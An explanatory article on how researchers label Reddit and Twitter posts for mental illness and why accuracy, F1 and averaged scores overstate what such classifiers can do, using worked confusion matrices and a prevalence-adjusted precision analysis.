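# How reliable are classifiers that infer mental illness from social media posts? Accuracy limits, unequal class sizes and what multi-class scores conceal

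## What the classifiers do and where their labels come from

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does. For a little over a decade, researchers have also built classifiers for mental illness, which take a social media post, or everything a person has posted, and return a label such as "depression", "bipolar disorder", "PTSD" (post-traumatic stress disorder) or "none". The researchers hope to spot illness earlier than a clinic would and to track a population's mental health more cheaply than surveys can. Much of the data comes from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Of the 54 Reddit studies reviewed in *Studies of Depression and Anxiety Using Reddit as a Data Source*, 36 trained a classifier.

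These classifiers learn from thousands of posts already labelled for mental illness. The people who collect the posts have almost never met the people who wrote them, and most doubts about the classifiers' reliability concern how the posts were labelled.

### One post, from collection to score

In an invented example, a woman writes in r/Anxiety, "Third night awake. My chest goes tight whenever the phone buzzes, and lately I can't see why I'd bother getting up."

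A research team wants a model that sorts posts into anxiety, depression and neither. The team downloads everything from r/Anxiety and r/depression, then adds posts from travel and sport forums as a control class, which it assumes show no condition. It labels the woman's post "anxiety" because she put it in r/Anxiety, without anyone reading it.

After deleting duplicates and posts in other languages, the team splits the remaining posts at random, often 80% for training and 20% for testing. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The team keeps the test posts out of training because a model can score well on posts it was trained on and still do badly on new ones.

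The woman's post is in the test set. The model gives each category a score, say 0.48 for depression, 0.41 for anxiety and 0.11 for none, and picks the highest, depression. Her post is labeled "anxiety" after the forum where she posted it, so the prediction counts as an error. The model got the forum wrong, but she may have both conditions or neither.

The team repeats this for every test post and counts the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true against predicted categories. Here is a made-up example with 100 posts.

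| True label | Predicted depression | Predicted anxiety | Predicted none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Anxiety | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| None | 3 | 2 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 16 | 32 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that fall on the diagonal, which is 40 + 8 + 25, or 73%. Recall is the share of the posts in a row that the model labelled correctly. It found 8 of the 20 true anxiety posts, so recall for anxiety is 40%. The woman's post is one of the nine it labelled as depression instead. Precision is the share of the posts in a column that the model labelled correctly. Of the 16 posts it labelled as anxiety, 8 had that label in the dataset, so precision for anxiety is 50%. Neither figure can be calculated from the accuracy alone.

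F1 combines precision and recall for one category through the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 0.44 for anxiety and 0.78 for depression. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which matters when a model labels very few people. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) tested one such model on *SMHD*, a dataset of Reddit users who reported a diagnosis. It wrongly labelled no one as having schizophrenia (precision 100%) but found only 2.25% of the people with that label (recall). Its F1 was 4.4%, whereas an ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 51%.

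### Kinds of prediction

The toy model is multi-class, meaning it must pick exactly one of several categories. A binary classifier chooses between two, usually one condition and controls. *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015) describes a competition on Twitter data with three binary problems: depression against control, PTSD against control, and depression against PTSD. A multi-label classifier may assign several conditions to the same person, or none.

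The choice matters for people with two conditions, because a multi-class model can give them at most one of their two correct labels. Among the diagnosed users in SMHD, 26.7% reported more than one diagnosis. A binary score is also a poor guide to how well a model tells conditions apart. When Cohan and colleagues ran the same algorithms both ways, their best overall model had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.58 for separating one condition from controls, but 0.28 for identifying which conditions, if any, a user had reported.

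Classifiers also differ in whether they label single posts or people. A user-level model works from a person's post history, which included up to 3,000 tweets per user in the 2015 competition. SMHD is a user-level dataset whose makers deleted every post that appeared in a mental-health forum or used mental-health vocabulary, for both diagnosed users and controls. The woman's post from r/Anxiety would be removed, so the model would have to work from whatever she wrote about other subjects, such as films or football. Both kinds of system might be described as "detecting anxiety", although a post-level model trained with forum names as labels mostly has to recognise what a message is about.

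### Where the labels come from

The best label would come from a clinician who had examined the writer. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, explains why researchers seldom have one: recruiting patients is slow, the privacy problems are serious, and the work needs clinical partners. So they turn to proxy labels, inferred from what people do online, which cost little and require no contact with anyone. (Models that De Choudhury's group trained on three such proxies did poorly on diagnosed patients.)

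**Community membership** is the easiest proxy to collect. Anyone who posts in r/depression, or follows an account about depression, counts as depressed. Gkotsis, Oellrich and colleagues (2017), in *Characterisation of mental health conditions in social media using Informed Deep Learning*, labelled posts by forum and checked who the forums were for. r/Anxiety does not distinguish between sufferers and their relatives, and one of the three bipolar forums they merged is for partners of people with the disorder. r/depression does not require a diagnosis. Two of the researchers read ten random posts from each of 16 forums, and in r/depression they often found people who were sad about some event and used "depressed" in the everyday sense. They dropped r/Aspergers because six of its ten posts had little directly to do with the condition, but kept r/autism, where the posts mostly described family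 members. Labelling by forum therefore wrongly includes relatives and people who are sad about an event, and it misses everyone who has the condition but discusses it elsewhere or not at all.

This method is still in use. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) labels posts using forum names and a search for people who say they are ill, and takes its controls from forums such as r/politics and r/bicycletouring. It defines a "mental disorder" post as one that explicitly mentions mental illness, emotional disturbance or a clinical diagnosis. This definition depends on a post's topic rather than its writer's health, so a woman's post about her brother's psychosis could meet it, while a depressed cyclist's question about tyres in r/bicycletouring would count as a control.

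**Self-reported diagnosis** is a stricter method, in which a program searches for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with" near the name of a condition. Early patterns produced many false matches. Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, matched about 6,000 users for bipolar disorder. After removing jokes and quotations by hand, and dropping accounts with too few tweets or too little English, they had 394. Later patterns are much more accurate. Cohan and colleagues checked 500 matched Reddit posts and found 18 false ones, mostly negations, hypotheticals and diagnoses that a doctor had since withdrawn. They also required the condition's name to appear within 40 characters of the phrase. With that rule, precision on 900 new posts averaged 95.8% and was lowest for anxiety, at 90%. Results were weaker in Arabic. For *CARMA* (2025), a dataset of Arabic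 Reddit posts, researchers read 100 matches and rejected 17, typically because the writer was denying a diagnosis or describing someone else's.

All of these figures measure whether a person claims a diagnosis, and nobody checks whether the claim is true. Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *MindSET*, a Reddit dataset covering seven conditions. They treat the matches as gold labels, the field's term for an answer key, because they have no clinical truth to use instead. Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman thought that stigma made false claims unlikely, which seems fair. The larger worry is the people the method misses, including anyone without a diagnosis and anyone who keeps one private. Some conditions also rarely appear. The 2014 search found few or no people with Alzheimer's disease, and eating disorders were hard to find.

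Missed people also end up among the controls. The 2014 study used 5,728 random Twitter users as its control group and estimated that hundreds of them probably had one of the four conditions. Cohan and colleagues instead excluded anyone who had ever used a mental-health term. This leaves fewer missed people among the controls, but Reddit users who have never typed "depressed" are not very typical.

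In **expert appraisal**, someone reads the self-reported diagnoses and removes those that don't seem genuine. For *From ADHD to SAD* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015), one of the researchers read every matched statement and removed remarks like "the weather is totally bipolar". Earlier work had measured agreement between such readers at a kappa of 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. De Choudhury describes a study of schizophrenia on Twitter in which clinicians did the appraisal. A clinician who reads a user's timeline can exclude jokes and film quotations, but will still accept someone who sincerely repeats a mistaken diagnosis and may reject a real patient who writes with heavy irony. Appraisal only removes people from the sample, so those who never announced a diagnosis are still missing.

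**Questionnaires** reach some of those people. Volunteers fill in a standard symptom scale and share their posts. De Choudhury's group used this method with nearly 400 Twitter users and predicted depression with just over 71% accuracy. It covers only people who agree to take part and conditions with a scale that works online. A scale also measures current symptoms whatever their cause, so a grieving person can score above the threshold and a successfully treated patient can score below it.

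*Indicators of mental disorders in UK Biobank* compares the two kinds of label for 157,363 participants in a large British health study. Of those who reported having had a psychiatric diagnosis, 60% met the criteria for a disorder on symptom questionnaires, as did 15% of those who reported none. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46. Whichever disorder people reported, depression was the one the questionnaires most often indicated, which is a problem for any model that has to tell the disorders apart.

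**Clinical diagnosis**, from an interview or a medical record, wrongly labels the fewest people as having a disorder. In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) found 45 free-text datasets from outside social media, many of them clinical. Depression appears in 33 of them, while PTSD and bipolar disorder appear in the fewest. Clinical labels miss people who never see a clinician, and De Choudhury notes that most Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness go untreated or undertreated.

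Clinicians' diagnostic interviews also disagree with each other. *Persian Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview* compares two standard interviews on 170 people. Kappa was 0.88 for psychotic disorders and 0.32 for PTSD, though the PTSD figure depends on the five people whom at least one interview flagged.

### Early work on Twitter and Reddit

Before 2014 most of this research relied on surveys. That year a Twitter study instead used self-reported diagnoses of depression, bipolar disorder, PTSD and seasonal affective disorder. Its models identified 67% of the PTSD users and 48% of the depression users at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of controls. A year later *From ADHD to SAD* extended the method to ten conditions and paired each diagnosed user with a control of the same age and gender, as estimated by software from each person's language.

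Reddit offered longer posts and forum names that could serve as labels. In an early multi-class study, Gkotsis and colleagues used a small neural network to sort posts from 15 subreddits into 11 themes. It distinguished mental-health posts from other posts with 91.08% accuracy (169,807 of 186,445 in their confusion matrix). Its accuracy in choosing the right theme was lower, at 71.37%, which they describe as a weighted average. Recall ranged from 0.86 for opiates to 0.41 for addiction, with borderline personality disorder at 0.46, and the model often confused the self-harm forums with r/SuicideWatch. The themes were also very unequal in size, with 197,436 posts for depression and 4,360 for addiction.

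Those numbers are out of date as a measure of what software can do with text. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) is about large language models and the software agents built on them. The labels have changed much less. MindSET's diagnosis patterns are derived from the Twitter ones, and *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) takes its users directly from SMHD, so even a recent study can depend on Reddit posts written before 2018.

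## What accuracy and averaged scores conceal

In *A deep learning model for detecting mental illness from user content* (2020), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a model to tell posts in r/autism from posts in other mental-health forums. The model labelled 96.96% of the test posts correctly, but the same predictions had an F1 of 48.73% on the autism posts.

The gap arises because so few of the posts came from r/autism. The paper reports the model's accuracy, precision (48.08%) and recall (49.39%), from which we can calculate p, the share of autism posts in the test set. The model missed 50.61% of the autism posts, which makes 0.506p errors. For every post it rightly labelled "autism", it wrongly gave that label to about 1.08 others, which adds 0.533p. These errors total 3.04% of all posts, so 1.039p = 0.0304, and p is about 2.9%.

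Out of every 10,000 test posts, roughly 292 came from r/autism. The model correctly labeled 144 of them, missed 148 and put the autism label on 156 posts from elsewhere. Those 304 errors give it an accuracy of about 97.0%. A program that labeled every post "not autism" would make 292 errors and score 97.1%. The trained model is slightly less accurate but much more useful, since it finds about half of the autism posts and the program finds none.

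Kim and colleagues built six such models, one for each forum, and the same calculation works for all of them. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their published scores.

| Forum | Accuracy | F1 for the condition | Condition's share of test posts | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/depression | 75.1% | 79.5% | 67% | 67.2% |
| r/Anxiety | 77.8% | 56.3% | 34% | 65.6% |
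| r/bipolar | 90.2% | 53.0% | 15% | 85.5% |
| r/BPD (borderline personality disorder) | 90.5% | 48.2% | 14% | 86.5% |
| r/schizophrenia | 94.3% | 38.1% | 7% | 93.0% |
| r/autism | 97.0% | 48.7% | 3% | 97.1% |

The smaller the forum, the more accurate its model, from r/depression with 258,496 collected posts to r/autism with 7,142. Yet the least accurate model, for r/depression, has the best F1, and the schizophrenia model is 94% accurate but misses three of every four schizophrenia posts. Kim and colleagues noticed the mismatch for autism and blamed the unequal class sizes, but they still concluded that the approach "can accurately detect potential users" with psychological disorders. That conclusion has some support for r/depression, but for r/autism a program that never read the posts could be more accurate than the model.

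### One confusion matrix and its scores

When one model sorts posts into six categories, its scores can be averaged in more ways, and the choice of average matters more. Islam, Fields and Madiraju (2025), in *multiMentalRoBERTa*, published the full confusion matrix of such a model, so anyone can recompute its scores. They took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of general English text, and trained it further on labelled posts, giving more weight to mistakes on the rarer categories.

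The 6,970 texts came from several sources. The anxiety and PTSD posts came from r/anxiety and r/ptsd, and the suicidal ones from r/SuicideWatch. Most depression labels also depend on the forum. The stress category combines Reddit posts about abuse, money and relationships with short sentences in the style of text messages, while the "none" category came from two general-knowledge forums, r/explainlikeimfive and r/todayilearned. The median stress text has 26 words and the median depression text 119, so the model may have learned to separate those two partly by length. The test set held 697 texts, a tenth of the total.

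| True label | Predicted stress | Anxiety | Depression | PTSD | Suicidal | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 208 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 227 |
| Anxiety | 5 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Depression | 2 | 4 | 207 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 232 |
| PTSD | 7 | 4 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Suicidal | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 84 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 71 |
| Total | 224 | 47 | 229 | 39 | 89 | 69 | 697 |

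Recall (by row), precision (by column) and F1 follow from the matrix.

| Category | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Anxiety | 0.762 | 0.681 | 0.719 |
| Depression | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| PTSD | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.725 |
| Suicidal | 0.821 | 0.775 | 0.798 |
| None | 0.958 | 0.986 | 0.971 |

The diagonal adds up to 613, so accuracy is 613 ÷ 697, or 87.9%. This equals the average of the six categories' recalls, weighted by the number of posts in each. Stress and depression make up 459 of the 697 posts, so their recalls get about two-thirds of the weight, while those for anxiety and PTSD together get 12%.

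A macro average counts every category equally. Macro recall is (0.916 + 0.762 + 0.892 + 0.707 + 0.821 + 0.958) ÷ 6 = 0.843, and averaging the F1 column the same way gives a macro F1 of 0.839. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets macro recall as the probability that the model correctly labels a post drawn by choosing a category at random, then a post at random from that category.

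A weighted average multiplies each category's score by its number of posts, then divides the sum by the total number of posts. For F1 that is (227 × 0.922 + 42 × 0.719 + 232 × 0.898 + 41 × 0.725 + 84 × 0.798 + 71 × 0.971) ÷ 697 = 0.880. This is almost identical to the accuracy. The two are usually close because both give the most weight to the big categories, so reporting both adds little information. Opitz could find no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Weighted F1 can also rise when a model makes an additional error.

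"Macro F1" can also refer to two different calculations. Islam and colleagues averaged the six F1 scores. Other researchers average the precisions and the recalls separately, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For this matrix the second method gives 0.840, so the choice makes no difference, but the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz checked 42 papers on language processing competitions and found a formula for the chosen score in only 23.8% of them. One team entered a competition without realising that the organisers calculated macro F1 the other way.

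### The same predictions, scored differently

If the model missed every post from two of its five conditions, anxiety and PTSD, and classified the rest as before, it would lose 61 correct answers and still get 552 of 697 right, an accuracy of 79.2%. That would look respectable for a six-way choice, but macro recall would fall from 0.843 to 0.60.

Macro recall therefore reveals this failure, and it is the better single number for unequal classes. But a gain in one category can offset a loss in another. A model that found every anxiety and PTSD post but only 24 of the 84 suicidal ones, with the other rows unchanged, would have a macro recall of 0.842. Hardly anyone would consider it equivalent to the real model, since missing a suicidal post may do far more harm than missing an anxiety post, and the average gives both classes equal weight.

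The opposite approach is to merge categories. If stress, anxiety, depression, PTSD and suicidal all become "any condition", a PTSD post that the model labelled as stress now counts as correct. Only four of the same 697 predictions are still wrong (one stress post labelled "none" and three "none" posts labelled as stress or depression), so accuracy is 99.4%. A paper could truthfully report this accuracy at detecting mental-health posts even though its model mislabels three in ten PTSD posts.

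The merged task is easy partly because the "none" posts came from forums on other subjects. A post explaining how a refrigerator works does not read much like one in r/SuicideWatch. The early forum classifier of Gkotsis and colleagues was also much better at separating mental-health posts from the rest than at identifying their theme.

### How much 41 posts can show

The PTSD recall of 0.707 comes from 29 correct answers out of 41, and another 41 posts from the same source would probably have given a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval is a range that reflects this uncertainty, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives an interval of about 0.56 to 0.82 for PTSD, so the model may miss fewer than one PTSD post in five or more than two in five. For stress, with 227 posts, the interval is narrower,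 from 0.87 to 0.95.

Comparisons between small categories are therefore close to meaningless. Anxiety has a higher recall than PTSD in the table (0.762 against 0.707), but its interval, 0.61 to 0.87, covers most of PTSD's. Islam and colleagues also tested MentalBERT, which other researchers had trained on mental-health forums. Its PTSD recall was 0.732, meaning it identified 30 of the 41 PTSD posts, compared with 29 for the model in the table.

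Macro averages make this worse, since they give the least certain class scores the same weight as the most certain. Misclassifying one more PTSD post lowers macro recall by 0.4 percentage points, nearly six times as much as misclassifying one more depression post. Estimating PTSD recall to within five points either way would take a test set with about 320 PTSD posts, and the whole dataset, including training posts, has 414. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or any difference between r/ptsd and the places where someone might use the model.

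### What happened when stress was removed

Islam and colleagues then dropped the stress category and retrained the model on the remaining five, which raised macro F1 from 0.839 to 0.870. F1 rose from 0.719 to 0.814 for anxiety and from 0.725 to 0.883 for PTSD. They concluded that stress is a confounding label that pulls examples away from more specific conditions, and that leaving it out reduces ambiguity.

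In the six-category test, the model wrongly labeled 15 posts as anxiety, seven of which were stress posts. Deleting the 227 stress posts from the matrix raises precision for anxiety from 32 out of 47 to 32 out of 40, and F1 to 0.780. This accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement without changing any of the model's predictions.

The rest comes from the anxiety posts themselves, since the retrained model found 35 of the 42 where the old one found 32. But the old model had labelled five anxiety posts "stress", an error the new one can't make because it no longer has that label. The old model got 32 of the other 37 right, or 86%, compared with 83% for the new model on all 42. With so few posts the difference is noise, but there is no sign that the new model identifies anxiety posts any better.

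On a real platform, stressed people keep posting, and a five-category model has to label each of their posts as a condition or as "none". The published five-category test contains no stress posts, so its scores don't measure how the model would handle them. Removing the stress category may also have made other labels less reliable. Precision for suicidal posts fell from 0.775 to 0.729, and the new model labelled two of the 71 control posts "suicidal", while the old one had labelled none. Islam and colleagues attribute the fall in precision to borderline cases that used to go into the stress category.

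### From a test set to a feed

In this test set, 12% of the posts are suicidal. The share on any general platform is much smaller, and precision depends heavily on that share.

The calculation needs three quantities. One is recall. Another is prevalence, the share of all posts that really are suicidal. The third is the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-suicidal posts that the model wrongly labels "suicidal". Correct alarms, as a fraction of all posts, equal recall × prevalence. False alarms equal the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms:

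precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In a set of 100,000 posts of which 0.5%, or 500, are suicidal, a model with a recall of 0.82 would find 410 of the 500. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other 99,500 posts, it would raise about 498 false alarms, and its precision, the share of flagged posts that are suicidal, would be 410 ÷ 908, or 45%. If it wrongly flagged 4.2%, it would raise about 4,180 false alarms, and precision would drop to 9% with recall unchanged.

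| Share of posts that are suicidal | Precision if the model wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest | Precision if it wrongly flags 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, as in the test set | 96% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 8% | 1% |

The 0.5% prevalence is an assumption and may be too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of chatbot messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. People talk to a chatbot differently from how they post in public, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it is why the table includes its bottom row. Because such messages are so rare, OpenAI accepts some false positives in its own detection, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

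The six-category model labelled none of the 71 control posts "suicidal", but 71 posts are too few to establish its false-positive rate precisely. If the true rate were 4%, a run of 71 posts without a false alarm would still happen about one time in 18. By the rule of three, after zero events in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, which here is 4.2%. Medical researchers use this rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect, as in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The perfect score on control posts is therefore compatible with 45% precision and with 9%. The five-category version, with two false alarms in 71, would have a precision of about 13% at the same prevalence.

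Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 control posts with no false positives. Reaching 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.5% would require a rate below 0.05%, and showing this would take more than 6,500 control posts with no false positives.

Even those numbers hold only if the control posts resemble those in the feed. Of the 20 posts the model wrongly labelled "suicidal" in the test, 19 were depression posts. A platform where many users write about grief or breakups would therefore produce more false alarms than one full of questions about household appliances.

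*Reading Between the Signs* (2025) tests a model that predicts future suicidal ideation and behaviour from teenagers' posts, on a set where about 4% of cases are positive. Recall was 0.71 and precision was 0.10. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the two classes, was 0.73, which implies that the model wrongly flagged about 25% of the negative cases. At a 4% base rate, those figures give a precision of 0.11, close to the observed value. The paper defends accepting so many false positives on the ground that a missed case could lead to a death. That is a reasonable position, though it depends on what happens to the nine in ten flagged people who are false positives.

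Opitz explains why a change in the class mix affects precision but not recall. Recall uses one row of the confusion matrix, which doesn't change when posts from other categories are added. Precision uses a column, which includes posts from other categories misclassified as this one, and these errors increase as the other categories grow. If a paper reports recall for each category, a reader can therefore estimate precision on a different mix, but the reverse is impossible. The estimate holds only if the posts within each category stay similar. On outside data from the eRisk competition, this model's F1 for depression was 0.70 instead of 0.90.

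Accuracy also depends on the mix of categories. If 95% of the posts in a feed were "none" and each of the other five categories made up 1%, the six-category model, with its published recall for each category, would be 95.1% accurate, compared with 95.0% for labelling every post "none".

Researchers who choose their test posts by hand can't later work out from them how a classifier would perform on a real feed. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide-risk measurement, acknowledges that because its sampling was purposive, its class proportions can't show how common such posts are on a platform, how many alerts a system would raise or how precise it would be. It proposes recording how likely each post was to enter the sample, so that researchers can reweight the results to match a real feed and report precision for a fixed number of alerts. It would also report whether a post is about suicide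 separately from how severe it is, which would prevent the merging that raised a score from 87.9% to 99.4%.

### Balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation

**Balanced accuracy**, one of several scores meant to fix the problems with accuracy, is the mean of the recalls for each category. With several categories, it is the same as macro recall. The six-category model scores 0.843, while a model that always gives the same label would score one divided by the number of categories, here 0.167, whatever the class sizes. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which category is weak. It also doesn't measure precision, so a model can score 0.73 even when nine in ten of its positive predictions are wrong.

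**Kappa**, which the previous section used for agreement between two raters, can also compare a model's labels with the correct ones. It measures how far accuracy exceeds what the model would score by assigning its labels at random in the same proportions. That expected accuracy is the true share of posts in each category times the predicted share, summed over all categories. For the six-category matrix the sum is 0.247, so kappa is (0.879 − 0.247) ÷ (1 − 0.247) = 0.84. Kappa gives a much fairer picture than accuracy. Kim and colleagues' autism model has 97% accuracy but a kappa of 0.47, and the program that always answers "no" has a kappa of 0.

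Kappa can still be fairly high when a model fails on whole classes. If the model labelled as stress every anxiety and PTSD post it now gets right, kappa would fall only from 0.84 to 0.71. Kappa also depends on the class mix. A binary detector with a recall of 0.82 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% has a kappa of 0.82 on a test set split evenly between the two classes, but the same detector has a kappa of 0.58 on a feed where 0.5% of posts are positive.

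The **Matthews correlation coefficient** measures the correlation between predictions and true labels, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. With two classes, it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, including the true negatives. It is 0.47 for the autism model, and the usual multi-class version is 0.84 for the six-category model, both the same as kappa to two decimals. Like kappa, it doesn't show which category fails or how much the class mix contributed. Opitz points out that an extra error can sometimes raise both kappa and the Matthews coefficient. In *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have been using macro-averaged and micro-averaged versions for three or more categories without clearly defining either, and they supply definitions and confidence intervals.

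Most of these papers lead with F1, which leaves out correctly rejected cases, so its value depends on which class is called positive. For the r/autism model, the same predictions give an F1 of 48.73% on the autism posts and 98.44% on the others. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures for two-class medical models by two standards. A measure should, on average, give its best value to a model whose probabilities are correct. It should also either measure only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of different errors. F1 was the only one of the 32 to fail both. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation all failed the first at most of the thresholds a clinic would use.

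In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies and found 35 that used recall, precision, F1 or AUC, which they consider suitable for unequal classes. These measures are better than accuracy alone, but precision still depends on how common the condition is in the test set. If 12% of the test cases are suicidal, the precision figure applies only to populations with that same share.

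AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. It does not depend on prevalence, and Van Calster and colleagues defend it against the criticism that it misleads when cases are rare. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, and a measure of net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. They give no minimum AUC for a model to count as useful. AUC covers every threshold, but a deployed system has to use one. A confusion matrix like the one above doesn't contain enough information to calculate AUC, because it records only the label the model chose and not how close the second choice was.

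## Benchmark experiments and why their scores disagree

RoBERTa, the language model behind the six-category example, has scored very differently when trained on different multi-class datasets. *Exploring Hybrid and Ensemble Models for Multiclass Prediction of Mental Health Status* (Zanwar, Wiechmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.27 when sorting Reddit posts into stress, five diagnosed conditions and a control class. Combining it with three other models raised this to 0.31. *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (Hasan, Saquer and Zhang, 2025) reports RoBERTa F1 scores from 0.91 for depression to 0.99 for the controls on a task that sounds almost identical, with six conditions and a control class.

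Two other studies reported scores in between. Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2020), in *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, reported 0.89 on posts they had collected. Ameer, Arif and colleagues (2022), in *Mental Illness Classification on Social Media Texts*, reused those posts and got 0.83.

| Study | RoBERTa's average F1 | Best category | Worst category |
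|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 0.95 | control, 0.99 | depression, 0.91 |
| Murarka and colleagues | 0.89 | none, 0.99 | depression, 0.84 |
| Islam and colleagues | 0.84 | none, 0.97 | anxiety, 0.72 |
| Ameer and colleagues | 0.83 | none, 0.98 | anxiety, 0.76 |
| Zanwar and colleagues | 0.27 | stress, 0.76 | PTSD, 0.01 |

Much stronger language models exist now, so these scores are a poor guide to what current software can do. They are still useful because the model is nearly the same in every row (Islam and colleagues used a larger version), so most of the gap between 0.27 and 0.95 must come from differences in the posts and labels.

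| Dataset | Size | Basis of the label | What the researchers removed | Class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 105,000 posts | forum, plus a self-reported diagnosis | users with no such report; users active in two or more mental-health forums | equal, 15,000 each |
| Murarka and colleagues | 17,159 posts | forum | posts with ten or fewer upvotes, and very short posts | nearly equal, 2,478 to 3,082 |
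| Islam and colleagues | 6,970 texts | mostly forum | texts over 400 words | 414 to 2,322 |
| Zanwar and colleagues | 14,347 posts | self-reported diagnosis; crowd workers' ratings for stress | all mental-health content from diagnosed users; all but one post per diagnosed user | 1,600 to 1,857 per condition, 3,501 controls |
| SMHD, by Cohan and colleagues | 20,406 diagnosed users and 335,952 controls | self-reported diagnosis | all mental-health content; controls unlike the diagnosed users in their posting habits | unequal |

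### Filtering towards clear cases

Hasan and colleagues started with all 3.3 million posts made up to December 2022 in r/ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), r/Anxiety, r/Bipolar, r/Depression, r/Schizophrenia and r/CPTSD (complex post-traumatic stress disorder). They provisionally labelled each post with the name of its forum.

They then used search patterns to find users who had stated their own diagnosis, and kept only those users' posts. This should remove most of the relatives and most of the people who are wondering whether they have depression.

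Next they deleted everyone who had posted in two or more mental-health forums, reasoning that such mixed contributions "could introduce noise". This step removes many people with two conditions, as well as people who haven't worked out which forum fits them. Multiple diagnoses are common among Reddit users who report one, as SMHD showed. The woman in the invented example would remain in the dataset only if she had reported a diagnosis and had never posted in r/depression.

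After this processing, 643,000 posts remained, about 19% of the original number. The share kept was 34% for r/ADHD, 13% for r/Depression and 12% for r/CPTSD. Hasan and colleagues don't say how many posts each filter removed, but the total matters because an F1 of 0.95 describes the model's performance only on the fifth of posts that were easiest to label.

The control posts came from r/Politics, r/Sports, r/BicycleTouring and r/Confidence. Hasan and colleagues chose several subjects to make the model rely more on signs of illness than on topic. Adding more unrelated subjects can't achieve that, because posts about cycle routes and elections are both easy to tell from posts about panic attacks. The model could also use length and links to identify control posts. They averaged 80 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 160 for CPTSD posts, and contained about 14 times as many links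 as posts about depression or anxiety.

The team then drew 15,000 posts per category, which raised the share of schizophrenia posts from 3% of the filtered collection to 14% of the sample. Precision for schizophrenia would therefore be lower on the forums' natural mix of posts.

Finally, Hasan and colleagues shuffled the posts and set aside 20% for testing, or 3,000 per category. They split the data by post rather than by user, so one person's posts could appear in both the training and the test data. A model can learn to recognise a writer from a recurring story about a job, a drug or an ex-husband, and then predict the label that writer had in training. This shortcut is unusually reliable here because the earlier filter left every diagnosed user with exactly one label. How much it raised the scores depends on how many posts each user contributed, which the paper doesn't report.

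The remaining errors reflect how similar the categories' vocabularies are. Hasan and colleagues measured how far the word frequencies of each pair of categories differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Controls were about 0.41 from the conditions, while the conditions were between 0.18 and 0.23 from one another. The closest pair was depression and bipolar disorder, which also had the two lowest F1 scores.

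The results table lists an "accuracy" for each category that looks like separate confirmation of the F1, but in every cell it equals the recall. Ordinary accuracy would also count posts from other categories. For depression, RoBERTa missed 230 of the 3,000 posts and wrongly applied the label to about 287 others. That is about 517 errors in 21,000 posts, or an accuracy of 97.5%, but the table gives 92.33%. The mistake makes the model look worse, and the "accuracies" of 92% to 99% only repeat the recall column.

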